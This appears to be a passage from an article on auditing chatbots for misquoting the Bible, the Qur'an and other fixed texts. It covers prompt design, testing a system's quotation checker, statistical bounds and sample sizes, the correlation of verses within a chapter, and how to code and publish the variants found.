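Suppose a chatbot misquotes 2% of famous passages, 10% of moderately known ones and 40% of obscure ones. The simple average of these rates is about 17%, but the error rate in ordinary use depends on how often users request each kind of passage. If 80% of requests are for famous passages, 15% for moderately known ones and 5% for obscure ones, users would get a misquotation about 5% of the time.

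The auditors should ask for each passage several times, in a new conversation each time. Making each of 300 requests five times gives 1,500 answers, which show whether an error is stable or occasional. These answers aren't independent tests, because a memorised mistake tends to recur, so the auditors can calculate an error rate for each passage and average those rates.

An audit should include general questions, such as what the Bible says about worry, as well as direct requests such as "Quote Philippians 4:6 in the 2011 NIV". Direct requests are easier to score, but many people only ask general questions, and the chatbot quotes a verse or two in its explanation. Because the model chooses which passages to quote, as in IslamicEval, these results need their own table, with the number of quotations and the number of answers that contained none. A person should also check a sample of the answers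 to general questions for quotations that the program missed.

If the system inserts stored text or has its own checker, the auditors should test that part too. They can give the checker both correct quotations and altered ones, for example with a synonym swapped in, "not" removed or "shall" changed to "should". The altered quotations show whether a checker that never raises an alarm is working. The auditors can also request a verse that doesn't exist and an edition that the database doesn't hold.

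### How many quotations are enough

If an audit finds no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. Suppose the true rate is $p$ and the $n$ quotations are independent. The chance of finding no errors is $(1-p)^n$, and the upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$

If an audit of 300 quotations finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is almost exactly 1%. That result can't rule out an error rate of one in 150, which would be serious for a service that answers millions of questions. Three errors in 300 would raise the bound to about 2.6%. For a single group of 50 passages, such as the obscure long ones, the bound is 5.8% even with no errors, so the audit is much less informative about that group than about the whole sample.

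Comparing two systems takes more quotations. To tell an error rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$, each system needs about

$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$

The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 15% and 10%, the formula gives about 680 quotations per system. Kaiser's test used five passages per model, which is far too few for such a comparison.

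Testing both systems on the same passages can reduce the number needed, because they will often misquote the same difficult ones. The auditors then compare only the passages that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. If the systems' error rates are 15% and 10%, and both misquote the same 7% of passages, about 340 passages are enough. If their errors are unrelated, using the same passages barely reduces the number needed.

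### Why neighbouring verses count for less

All these calculations assume that quotations are independent, but verses from the same chapter are not. A model that has memorised one verse of Psalm 23 has probably memorised the others, since people usually copy the psalm as a whole. A model that begins a chapter in the wrong translation may continue in it. Ten verses from one chapter therefore provide less information than ten verses from ten chapters.

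Statisticians measure this similarity with a number $\rho$, which is 0 if verses in the same chapter are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With $m$ verses from each chapter, the effective sample size is roughly

$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$

Suppose the auditors take ten verses from each of 30 chapters, and $\rho$ is 0.2. Their 300 verses then provide as much information as about 107 independent ones. If they find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 2.8% instead of 1%. If $\rho$ were 1, they would have only 30 independent tests, however many verses they scored from each chapter.

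The Bible has well over a thousand chapters, so the NIV audit can take every passage from a different one. The Qur'an has only 114, so an audit of 300 verses has to use some chapters more than once and adjust the calculation, because verses from the same chapter are not independent tests. The same applies to sections of the same statute and to quotations in the same answer. The thousands of quotations in IslamicEval all come from answers to 251 questions, so they can't each be counted as an independent test.

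### Coding and publishing the variants

A program can find the differences, but people need to decide how much they matter. Two coders should independently apply the three-part scheme of change, effect and cause, without knowing which system produced the quotation. The auditors should report how often the coders disagreed.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked their automatic judge in a similar way. Two people labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts and reached a high kappa of 0.853. Both had helped write the paper, so independent coders might have agreed less. If an audit finds few misquotations, people can code them all. A larger audit could use a model to sort them first, but people should still check a random sample and every misquotation of a law or standard that the model labels harmless.

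The auditors should then publish every variant, with the reference, the edition, the correct words, the model's words and both coders' decisions. They should also publish the prompts and the number of refusals. Readers who care only about changes of meaning could then exclude changed commas from the count, though a Bible translator might want to include them.

According to Australian Prayer Network, YouVersion decided not to launch a public chatbot for theological questions because models misquote the Bible too often. A list of the variants behind YouVersion's figures would let anyone calculate how many of the errors involved only commas.

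Auditors could publish a list of variants even for a copyrighted text, such as a modern translation or an ISO standard, because the list contains only the words that differ and perhaps a few on either side. Anyone who owns a copy of the text could then check the list against it.
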